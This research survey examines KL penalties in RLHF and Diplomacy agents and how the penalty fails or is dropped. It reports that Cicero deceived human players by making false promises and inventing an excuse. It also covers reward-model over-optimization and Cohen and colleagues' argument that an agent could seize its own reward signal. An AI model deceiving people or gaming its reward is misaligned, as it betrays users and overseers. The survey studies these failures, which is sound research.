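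Besides the penalty, steps 1 and 2 keep this agent near human play. Step 1 discards every action outside the 30 candidates, so even with λ = 0 the agent chooses among actions that people might take. The value estimates in step 2 come from human games.

### Prediction and strength in no-press Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues measured how often each method's most probable order for a unit matched the human player's order in 226 human games kept out of training. They also had each method play 700 games against six copies of the imitation policy.

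With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored higher still but predicted less accurately, though it still beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. The gain in score may depend on the opponents, which were imitation agents, because planning for human-like moves is an advantage against them. DORA and the human-started agent, which learned by self-play with no KL penalty, predicted only 29.1% and 37.8% of orders.

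A second test drew all seven players at random from a pool of eight agents, some human-like and some not. piKL with λ = 0.001 came first with 32.9%. RMBot, which searches without a penalty and uses a different equilibrium-finding algorithm, regret matching, came second with 31.3%. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Both scored far above the imitation policy's 7.9%, mostly because of planning. The penalty's clearer benefit is that it makes the plans look human.

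None of the Diplomacy papers uses the ultimatum game as an illustration in its main text. Jacob and colleagues use Blotto as their small game, in which two players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields. Their measurements don't isolate fairness or punishment. The accuracy figure, like an average KL divergence, would barely change if the policy lost a norm that matters in only a few situations, such as retaliation against a traitor.

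The piKL paper cites robotics research that uses a KL penalty to learn from human demonstrations. It also cites AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II, which learned by self-play with a penalty for leaving a policy trained on human games. That penalty was meant to help exploration and keep AlphaStar's strategies varied. Jacob and colleagues say their purpose is different, since they want the search to approximate human play. The paper cites no work on RLHF or dialogue, although Jacob and his coauthor Jacob Andreas had published on semantic drift with Mike Lewis that same year.

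### Planning for several kinds of player

Using a single λ treats every player as equally careful. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* (Bakhtin et al., 2022) replaced it with a probability distribution over λ, in a method called DiL-piKL, for "distributional lambda". In each round of the search, the algorithm draws a λ for each player and uses it to compute that player's policy.

They give two interpretations. One is that the population contains several types of player, and nobody knows in advance which type they are facing. Players with a high λ follow human habits closely, while those with a low λ mostly play whatever scores best. The other interpretation concerns the shape of the predictions. With a single λ, the probability of an action falls exponentially as its expected score drops, so serious blunders get almost no probability.

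For example, suppose two actions are equally common among people, but one has an expected score 0.2 lower. A player with λ = 0.01 chooses the worse one about twice in a billion tries. If half the players have λ = 0.1 and half have λ = 0.001, the overall rate is 6%. The mixture can therefore represent precise play by some opponents without ruling out bad moves by others.

After the first turn, DiL-piKL predicts the players' actions with values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1, but chooses the agent's own action with λ = 0.0001. At that setting, a difference of 0.001 in expected score multiplies the odds between two actions by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the penalty has little effect and the agent can play differently from the people it models. Its play suits human partners mainly because it responds to predictions of what people will do. On the first turn, the agent chooses its own action with λ = 0.01,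 which makes its openings more varied and closer to human ones.

This differs from RLHF, where the penalty restrains the agent itself. In Diplomacy, the penalty can be strong on the model of other people and weak on the agent. A human norm then influences the agent mostly through its consequences. If people in the data retaliate after a betrayal and the anchor policy has learned this, the planner can include the harm from retaliation when it evaluates betraying them. The weak penalty gives it little reason to retaliate itself when that would lower its score.

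Bakhtin and colleagues also used DiL-piKL for reinforcement learning. The training works like DORA's, except that DiL-piKL computes the equilibrium on every turn, using a fixed anchor policy. The value network therefore learns what a position is worth when human-like players continue the game. A network trained only on human results or on imitation agents tends to misjudge positions that require accurate play, such as a defensive line that holds only if nobody makes a mistake.

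The Diplodocus agent had two versions. Diplodocus-Low trained with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. DORA and a similar agent that started from human data became worse at predicting human moves as they trained. Diplodocus-High became much stronger while still predicting human moves accurately.

### The 200-game tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues then tested four agents against 62 people, from beginners to experts, in 200 no-press games. Each game had one agent and six people. Players knew that every game included an agent but not which player it was. The organizers paid them by the hour, not by results, to discourage collusion.

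The fourth agent, BRBot, is trained the same way as Diplodocus, except that it assumes the other six players follow the imitation policy exactly and looks for the best response to them. It therefore also relies on human data. The ranks in the table are by Elo rating, which accounts for opponents' strength, among the 43 participants with at least five games.

| Agent | Average score over 50 games | Standard error | Rank |
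|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 | 32 |

The two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. Two people had higher averages, but they played only one or two games.

DORA's result is the first in this line of work to show an agent trained purely by self-play doing poorly with people in the seven-player game. It scored about half as much as Diplodocus, a gap of nearly three standard errors. Diplodocus's lead over BRBot is less than one standard error, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament doesn't clearly separate the two agents. They had better evidence from games among programs, where Diplodocus-Low averaged 29% and BRBot 18%, each with a standard error of 1 point. They attribute the difference to BRBot's assumption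 that its opponents play like an imitation policy, which blunders more than real people do.

Three expert players also reviewed the agents' tournament games without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, and all three chose one as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. The sample is small, but this is the closest these experiments came to testing whether people consider an agent a good ally.

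### Cicero's moves and Cicero's words

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, published in *Science* by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues in November 2022, added language to the project. It presented Cicero, an agent that plays the full game, including negotiation. The article also makes a connection to the negotiation agents of 2017 that the RLHF papers do not. It cites Lewis and colleagues, along with the semantic drift paper by Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, for the finding that self-play can produce uninterpretable language. Mike Lewis co-wrote all three papers. Cicero's KL penalty, however, came from piKL, and the article's main reference list includes no paper on RLHF.

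Cicero consists of several parts, which stay near human behavior in different ways.

| Part | What it determines | What keeps it near human behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Value network | How good a position is | Self-play with piKL and a fixed human anchor |
| Planner | Predicted moves of other players | piKL with an anchor that takes the conversation into account |
| Choice of action | Cicero's own orders | A small bonus for orders people would probably give |
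| Dialogue model | Wording of messages | Imitation of human messages, with no reward training |
| Filters | Which messages Cicero sends | Classifiers and checks against the plan |

Bakhtin and colleagues built the dialogue model by training a general language model with 2.7 billion parameters to predict messages from 40,408 human games, which contained about 12.9 million messages in total. They judged that simulating conversations during self-play would take too much computation, so they used reinforcement learning only for the move and value networks. Cicero's English therefore could not drift like that of jointly trained negotiators, and it needed no KL penalty.

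Conversation affects the planner because the anchor policy is an imitation policy that takes messages as input. In one example, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw its fleet, and Cicero withdraws its own. If England replies with hostility, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and attacks first. If England asks it to abandon two valuable regions, Cicero does not comply, because the planner finds that doing so would leave it too exposed.

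The reward term in piKL also gives Cicero a rough defense against lies. When another player promises a move, that move becomes more probable under the anchor policy, but the planner lowers the probability if breaking the promise would benefit that player. Cicero has no separate component for detecting deceptive messages during play.

For itself, Cicero chooses the action with the highest value of

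u(a) + λ · ln τ(a), with λ = 0.003

where τ(a) is the probability that a person would take action a after the same conversation. This is the likelihood half of a KL penalty without the entropy half, so Cicero always takes the top action. The pull is weak. If people would choose one action ten times as often as another, the bonus for the common one is 0.003 · ln 10, or about 0.007. On a score that runs from 0 to 1, the rarer action wins as soon as it promises 0.7 percentage points more.

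### Tying messages to plans

A model that only imitates human messages does not base its messages on the moves Cicero is about to make. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore gave the dialogue model the planned actions of the sender and the recipient as an extra input, which they call an intent. To train the model, they needed an intent for each of the millions of human messages.

The team trained a separate network to infer the moves that a conversation implies, rather than using the moves that players went on to make. Players sometimes lie or change plans after sending a message, so the dialogue model would have learned to associate a promise of support with an attack. The training data for the separate network included only situations in which a lie detector had classified the player as truthful about their orders. For every message, this network predicted the moves that would follow if the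 conversation ended there, with an added exchange in which both sides agree.

A false promise of support in the data is therefore labeled "support", even if the player attacked. The dialogue model still learns from deceptive messages, but it learns to write messages like them when the planned moves match what they describe. On a small test set, the labels matched the messages' content 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

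During a game, the planner supplies the intent, which consists of an action for Cicero and one for the recipient. Cicero's action is the one it currently plans to take. For the recipient, Cicero chooses the action that is best for Cicero among those the recipient seems likely to take, so its requests are plausible for the other player.

Experts compared three versions of the dialogue model in 126 game situations, before any filtering.

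| Input to the dialogue model | Fits the game state | Fits the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and game state | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, game state and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Several filters then check each candidate message. A group of 16 classifiers, trained to tell human messages from corrupted or machine-written ones, caught 83% of nonsensical messages in a test. Another filter removes messages that make Cicero's planned moves seem less likely. In a test, it caught 65% of the messages it was meant to catch and removed 24% of all messages.

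A third filter estimates how a message would change the other players' actions and drops messages that would reduce Cicero's expected score. Without it, a model that describes its plans truthfully might warn a victim of an upcoming attack. The 2017 negotiation agents also scored candidate messages by their consequences, using rollouts, but they sent the message with the best score. Cicero's filter only discards messages that would hurt its score, which puts less pressure on the agent to find messages that mislead.

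### Results against people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August 19 and October 13, 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. It sent 5,277 messages, or about 132 per game. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five.

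These results don't show how much the KL penalty contributed, because Bakhtin and colleagues did not enter a version of Cicero without it in the league. They also did not enter versions without the intents or the filters. The evidence for the penalty comes from the no-press experiments, which compared agents with and without it, and the evidence for the intents and filters comes from the expert ratings.

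### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they reached human-level performance by controlling Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", although lying is common in Diplomacy. They base this claim about honesty mainly on Cicero's design, in which it describes the moves it actually plans, at least for the current turn, and a filter checks for contradictions. They also say Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans.

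In tests, about 7% of Cicero's unfiltered messages did not fit its plan. If the filter catches 65% of these and removes 24% of all messages, roughly 3% of the remaining messages don't fit, or around four per game. The tests were small and may not represent the league games, and some mismatches would be harmless confusion. The main article doesn't report how often Cicero's promises in the league matched its later moves.

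Even with a perfect filter, Cicero could break a promise. It recomputes its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and nothing binds the new plan to what it said earlier. Suppose it promises to retreat, and plans to, but new information then makes attacking look better. Only the bonus for human-like actions favors keeping the promise, and if people in that situation would retreat ten times as often as attack, the bonus is worth less than one percentage point of score. The planner also doesn't account for how a betrayal would affect relations with other players later in the game.

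Cicero's promises about future turns are tied even less closely to what it does, because an imitation model, not the planner, supplies the intents for those turns. Intents describe only moves, so they don't constrain what Cicero says about anything else.

In *AI Deception* (2024), a survey of deceptive behavior by AI systems, Peter Park and colleagues rejected the claim that Cicero was honest. In one of their examples, Cicero plays France and agrees with Germany on a move against England in the North Sea, then assures England that it will help defend the same area. In another, Cicero had been offline for several minutes and told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The second case fits the gap in the intents, because the dialogue model had learned how people excuse themselves and no part of Cicero checked whether the excuse was true.

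Such examples show that Cicero deceived people, but not how often. Wongkamjan and colleagues organized about two dozen new games to compare it with human players in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). Cicero consistently outplayed people but was worse at deception and persuasion, and the paper attributes its success more to tactics than to communication. This is compatible with the examples from Park and colleagues, because an agent can make false statements without being good at using them. Part of Cicero's apparent honesty may be a lack of skill at deception.

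The website tells its users that it takes part in AI research, but Bakhtin and colleagues did not tell players in the league games that one of them was an AI agent, Cicero. They wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and they expected people to treat a known AI agent differently. In earlier no-press experiments, some players had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it. No message during the 40 games suggested that anyone had recognized Cicero as an AI, and the team told the players after the research ended.

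## From 2022 to 2026: known failures of the penalty and its removal from some training

By the end of 2022, the KL penalty was a standard part of RLHF, but its users justified it mostly by experience. Researchers then studied what it can guarantee, and found that it limits how far a model moves from the reference policy more than it improves the direction of that movement, and that it can fail when reward errors are extreme or situations are unfamiliar. In 2025 and 2026, several teams removed it from training on reasoning and tool use, and one project did so for negotiation.

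### A prior that more training does not correct

Korbak and colleagues interpret the optimal policy, π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z, as a Bayesian posterior. On this view, the KL term is part of the goal, which is to update the original model to account for the reward rather than to find the single best output. They point out that reward training without the term degrades a model's language. A related method that also minimizes a divergence from a target distribution, but isn't reinforcement learning, works about as well as RLHF. They conclude that RLHF works more because it minimizes a divergence than because it maximizes reward.

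The Bayesian view separates choosing the wrong target from failing to reach the right one. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it gives little help with choosing β. They don't discuss what happens when the prior is wrong, but the effect can be derived from the formula.

In ordinary Bayesian inference, a wrong prior matters less as evidence accumulates. In reward training, r and β stay the same, so more training only brings the policy closer to the same posterior. Any error in the reference policy's odds carries over in full to the optimal policy's odds. Suppose people break a certain kind of promise 1% of the time, but the reference policy breaks it 10% of the time. If breaking the promise earns 3β more reward than keeping it, the optimal policy breaks it 69% of the time, compared with 17% if the reference policy were accurate.

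The reward isn't evidence about what people do, so the posterior generally doesn't estimate human behavior any better than the prior did.

### Over-optimizing a reward model

The reward can also be wrong. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model optimizes an imperfect reward model too hard. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" standard. It labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

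They used reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fit the gold scores well:

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d)

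The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. The gain falls back to zero at four times the divergence where the score peaks on the best-of-n curve, and at about 7.4 times on the reinforcement learning curve. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

Gao and colleagues also trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with several penalty weights. At a given divergence from the starting model, the gold score did not measurably differ between weights, but models trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores, so the gap between apparent and actual quality was larger. This may be because the penalty discourages changes that earn no reward, so more of the divergence goes toward raising the proxy score. They compare the penalty's effect on the gold score to that of stopping training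 early.

This is weaker evidence against the penalty than it may seem. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. They also trained with PPO, which already slows the drift by limiting each update. Early stopping is also useful when nobody can see the gold score. But in these experiments, the penalty didn't produce a better model than stopping at the right moment would have.

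### What later studies confirmed and changed

These experiments used GPT-3 models, but later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) and similar methods use the formula for the optimal penalized policy to train directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also over-optimize. With GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

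Gao and colleagues found that more comparison data helped, but had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most

σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning behind the data limit is simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nothing is known about the rest, so the best any method can do is pick the best relevant response among those 2M. The maximum of many normally distributed values grows very slowly with their number.

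Ten times as much data therefore supports only about 2.3 more nats of divergence. If every response is relevant to every prompt, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the upper limit on the gain by about 24%. The proof assumes that each response's reward is independent of the others, whereas real reward models generalize from one response to similar ones. The predicted pattern still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

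Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and a method that reweights the reference policy's outputs, not reinforcement learning, so they didn't retest Gao's comparison of penalty weights. Their results do support setting a KL limit according to the amount of data.

### When reward errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that limiting the divergence can fail to limit the harm from reward errors, even though it keeps the model from moving far from the reference policy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is error, and ask how often the reference policy's outputs have extreme errors.

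The effect of the KL penalty depends on whether the distribution of errors in the proxy reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If it does, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. Such a policy can raise the total probability of outputs that score above t to c/t. This adds roughly c or more to the average score, because each of those outputs scores more than t.

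The table shows the divergence for c = 10 with two reference distributions of scores. The probability of a score above t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed distribution and e^(−t) in the light-tailed one.

| Threshold t | New probability of a score above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
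| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

When the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can behave like the reference policy 99.999% of the time and still gain more than 10 points of reward on average from rare, enormous errors. If true utility is light-tailed, its average under such policies approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's. When the error is light-tailed, the same gain in reward always requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the reference policy.

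Kwa and colleagues also prove that the penalized objective can lead to good outcomes despite errors in the reward. If error and utility are independent and both have light tails, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's true utility grow without limit.

The best reply to the negative result comes from experiments in the same paper. The researchers examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, though one test with random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would diverge from the reference policy by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. The search couldn't cover every possible text, but it found no way to exploit the reward model while keeping the KL divergence small.

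A bounded reward also rules out the problem, because it limits the size of errors. Much reasoning training uses such a reward, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Kwa and colleagues caution that clipping a reward to bound it can do harm. For example, an agent that trades stocks would learn to ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

Light-tailed errors alone don't explain why true reward fell in Gao's results, where nothing suggested heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there depended on quality. In one of their examples, outputs of middling quality have large random errors, while very good and very bad outputs have none. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores all belong to middling outputs with large positive errors, so selecting for extreme scores yields no improvement.

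### A stronger divergence

In heavy-tailed cases, the KL penalty is weak because it depends on the logarithm of π/π_ref. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio itself. Suppose an agent gives 1% probability to an output that the reference policy produces once in a million tries, and otherwise matches that policy. The KL divergence is about 0.08 nats, but the average of π/π_ref over the agent's outputs is about 101, compared with 1 when the policies agree.

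Huang and colleagues study training on a fixed set of human comparisons. The data may contain little information about outputs that the reference policy rarely produces, so a model can find outputs whose estimated reward is mistakenly high. They argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent this. In theory, methods that use it may need data that cover every policy the model could learn. With the chi-squared divergence, the data need to cover only the good policy that the model is meant to match. Their method combines the two divergences by changing one line of DPO.

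This guarantee assumes that people's choices follow a standard formula based on a single hidden reward. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can offer the same guarantee for preferences in general.

A chi-squared penalty would also block Kwa's construction in many cases. The increase in average reward can't exceed the square root of the product of the chi-squared divergence and the reward's variance under the reference policy. If that variance is finite, a small divergence allows only a small gain. Some heavy-tailed reward distributions have infinite variance, though, and the bound doesn't limit the gain for those.

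A chi-squared penalty discourages rare actions more strongly than a KL penalty does, including unusual but better ones. Both penalties use the reference policy to determine which actions are rare, and neither measures whether those actions are good or bad.

### When the reference policy has to guess

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines reliance on the KL penalty. The title's advice would be sound if the reference policy were the trusted person, but in practice it is a model that predicts what the person would do, and closeness to the model doesn't imply closeness to the person.

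Suppose people never take a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of 0.1%. The model still predicts people very well, since their KL divergence from it is only 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the model exactly has a KL penalty of zero, but the agent's KL divergence from people is infinite because it sometimes takes that action.

A 0.1% risk may be tolerable, but the problem grows in unfamiliar situations, where a good predictor should be unsure. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of human behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. Their argument runs as follows:

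1. Take any program that predicts the recorded human actions well.
2. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on acts to get nearly the highest possible reward.
3. The data can't tell the two programs apart, because the event isn't in them. The predictor therefore favors the original only because it is shorter.
4. If the variant is Δ bits longer, it keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. Summed over all programs, this gives the reward-seeking behavior enough probability that an agent can adopt it after the event at a total KL cost of about 0.69Δ nats or less.

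If Δ were 100 bits, the agent could pursue reward for the rest of its existence with a total KL divergence of 69 nats from the reference policy, less than a single long answer can produce. This matters because Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance if an agent could get it only by taking control of its own reward signal.

More human data hardly helps. It makes simple unprecedented events rarer, so Δ grows, but Cohen and colleagues prove that it grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The imitation partner of 2017, which gave in to relentless demands, probably had a milder version of the same problem.

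Language models aren't ideal predictors of this kind, and the theorem shows that a harmful policy with a small KL penalty exists, not that training will find it. The theorem also treats everything the agent does as one long episode, whereas a chat model mostly answers separate prompts. To test the argument in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent with a KL penalty toward the language model Mixtral 8x7B. They report that Mixtral tended not to assign very low probability to simple behaviors and that the agent exploited this, with bad but not catastrophic results. They acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

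They don't recommend replacing KL with total variation distance, which adds up differences in probability. A limit of 0.1 on that distance would let an agent take a disastrous action 10% of the time, even if the reference policy perfectly copied a person who never takes it. A KL penalty toward that policy would forbid the action completely.

They propose changing the reference policy instead, to an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Unfamiliar situations then wouldn't force it to spread probability over actions people would never take. In theory this avoids the problem, but nobody can compute the ideal version, and they had no practical approximation to test.

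### Why reasoning training dropped the term

From 2025, the penalty became less common for a different reason. Developers increasingly trained language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Many used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO's standard objective includes a KL term, but setting β to 0 removes it.

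In his 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert says that teams training reasoning models often dropped the penalty to improve learning. He adds that there is less need for the penalty with checkable rewards because they are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. His examples from 2026 are two Chinese model families. The GLM-5 team removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot AI's published methods for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a penalty nor a reference policy.

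The formula for the optimal policy shows how the penalty can slow learning. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries and a correct answer earns 1 point. The best penalized policy solves it 96% of the time with β = 0.1, 2.7% of the time with β = 0.3, and only 0.27% of the time with β = 1. A large β therefore keeps the model from using methods it has only just discovered.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports experiments on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems with a KL penalty coefficient β between 0.05 and 1. In the configurations where training was stable, a higher β lowered scores both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task.

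Part of the damage may come from how programmers implement the penalty. The standard RLHF method subtracts the log ratio ln(π/π_ref) from the reward of each token. GRPO instead puts a different estimate into the training loss:

π_ref/π − 1 − ln(π_ref/π)

This estimate equals KL(π, π_ref) on average, but according to *A Comedy of Estimators*, its gradient at each token matches that of the opposite divergence, KL(π_ref, π). The gradient determines how training changes the model, so engineers who thought they were penalizing unusual tokens were instead penalizing the model for dropping tokens that are common under the reference policy.

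With β = 0.05, the standard RLHF form of the KL penalty outperformed GRPO's form by an average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on the other tasks for one model, and by 16% and 4% for the other. Some teams that found the penalty harmful may have tested only GRPO's form. But raising β hurt performance with both forms.

The penalty did help when training was highly asynchronous, meaning that the model learned from answers that older versions of itself had produced. Some of these runs became unstable without a penalty but stayed stable with β = 0.005.

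Another option is to relax the penalty only where it hinders learning. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning to extend it to eight. Success depended on a few tokens where the model had to stop treating numbers as shorter than they were. The standard penalty often pulled it back toward this error. Despite the title, they kept the penalty but weighted it by the original model's certainty at each token, and the model learned much better.

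This remedy is hard to reconcile with the argument of Cohen and colleagues. The reference policy's uncertainty in an unfamiliar situation is a reason to explore if a program can check the result, but a reason for caution if nobody can. Vassoyan and colleagues tested only addition, where checking is easy.

### Limits on drift from the sampling policy

Lambert describes a partial return of regularization in 2026, but now to keep training stable. Models often train on long tasks in which they use tools over many turns. The software that generates their actions may compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains them, and the model may change while a task is still running. The model then learns from actions that its current policy would choose with quite different probabilities, which can make training unstable.

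New methods therefore compare the policy being trained with the policy that produced the samples and ignore tokens on which the two differ too much. Lambert cites examples from GLM-5, Kimi and a method called Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization.

He also describes a direct test of the old penalty in TMax, a project he worked on that trains agents to use a computer terminal. Instability increased when tasks ran past ten turns and didn't occur in tasks under five turns. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team set β to 0 in its final method.

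The new limits, like PPO's limit on each update, measure distance from a recent version of the model. They keep training stable but don't keep the model near human data, so they don't replace a human-trained reference policy.

Even without a penalty, a model may drift less than expected. Lambert cites Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that when several policies solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model. This happens because the model learns from its own outputs, which are already likely under its current policy. In their experiments, the KL divergence on the new task predicted how much of its earlier skills a model forgot.

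This tendency protects old behavior that doesn't conflict with the reward. It gives no reason to expect a habit that lowers the reward to survive, since training keeps moving the policy away from it. Much training also still uses the penalty. Lambert says that current practice is either a small fixed β or, in many methods for training on checkable answers, no KL term.

### Negotiation training without a penalty

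*Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, March 2026) also reports training with β = 0, although the reward came from another language model's judgement, not a checkable answer. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open language model, to settle disagreements about values through negotiation. They had another model write 1,100 dilemmas, such as which of two patients should get a hospital's last ventilator, and prepared 25 pairs of opposing roles, such as cutting costs and maximizing quality.

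In each conversation, the learner took one role and a frozen copy of itself took the other. They had up to seven rounds to reach agreement, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether they agreed. The learner then summarized the solution, and GPT-4o-mini scored it from 0 to 5 for "collective agency", a goal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. If they failed to agree, the score was 0. Training applied to the learner's messages in the conversation, not to its summary.

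Unlike the frozen partner of 2017, this copy was updated during training, so its language could change along with the learner's. Anantaprayoon and colleagues removed the KL penalty because earlier work on reasoning had found that it can restrict exploration. They don't report a run with the penalty, so its effect on negotiation remains unknown.

During training, the agreement rate on evaluation dilemmas rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. GPT-5.2 then compared solutions from the trained and original models. It chose the trained model's handling of the conflict in 57% of decided comparisons when the models always used their most likely words, and in 63% when they sampled. A win counted only if GPT-5.2 chose the same solution regardless of which one it saw first.

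The team also tested general skills. Accuracy at following instructions went from 85.5% to 85.9%, and accuracy on difficult science questions went from 28.6% to 26.6%. These tests would reveal a severe loss of ability, but they don't measure language drift. The main results don't include the trained model's divergence from the original model or any measure of whether its messages kept their ordinary meaning.

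No people negotiated with the model or judged its solutions. Anantaprayoon and colleagues list human evaluation as future work and note that faster agreement may reflect premature compromise. In 2017, reward training made Lewis and colleagues' agents agree slightly more often with their simulated partner but less often with people, which is a further reason for caution.

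## Whether a reference penalty preserves fairness, punishment and honesty

The ultimatum game is a cleaner test of a single norm than the negotiation and Diplomacy experiments, which don't isolate one. In this game, a responder can refuse a proposed split and leave both players with nothing. Economists have run it since 1982, so there is a long record of what people do. With that record, we can use the formula for the optimal penalized policy to calculate how much of this behaviour should survive reward training.

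### How people respond to unfair offers

*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40.4% of the money on average and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. The rejection rate is low mainly because stingy offers are rare. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026) summarizes several meta-analyses and reports that the most common offer is half, while fewer than 4% of offers are a tenth or less. The minimum offer responders accept averages 27.1% of the money. Rejections fall roughly linearly as offers rise, from very common at the lowest offers to very rare at half.

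Responders care more about their share than about the amount they receive. In the regressions of Oosterbeek and colleagues, raising the offered share by one percentage point reduced rejections as much as increasing the total by 48%. For someone offered 40%, the extra percentage point raises the payment by only 2.5%, while the larger total raises it by 48%.

Many rejections also seem meant to punish. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* compares the ultimatum game with a version in which a responder who rejects an offer loses money but the proposer doesn't. People rejected 33.3% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5% in the other version. If they only wanted to vent their anger, the two rates should be closer, although people may also be less angry when rejection can't affect the proposer.

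The norm varies widely between societies. In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006), Henrich, McElreath and colleagues ran the game in 15 populations, including foragers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya and students in the United States. The stake was a day's local wage, and responders stated in advance which offers they would refuse. Overall, 56.5% refused an offer of 10%, but the refusal rate was below 15% in five societies and above 60% in four. In six of the 14 non-student populations, people also became more likely to refuse as offers rose above half.

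These rates aren't directly comparable with the 16.2% average, which covers the offers people actually received. Asking people to decide in advance also raises the rejection rate, by about 13 percentage points in the meta-analysis.

In another game, a third player could give up a fifth of their money to punish someone who had shared nothing. Two-thirds of players did so overall. The rate was about 28% among the Tsimane in Bolivia and the Hadza in Tanzania, and over 90% among the Gusii and Maragoli in Kenya.

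A reference policy averages over this variety if it cannot tell the societies apart. Suppose half the training data come from a society that refuses a certain offer 10% of the time and half from one that refuses it 70% of the time. The model would learn a refusal rate of 40%, which matches neither society. Low offers are also rare. At the usual rate, 5,000 recorded games would contain fewer than 200 offers of a tenth or less, so the model has little evidence about the situations where punishment matters most.

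### The price of accepting a low offer

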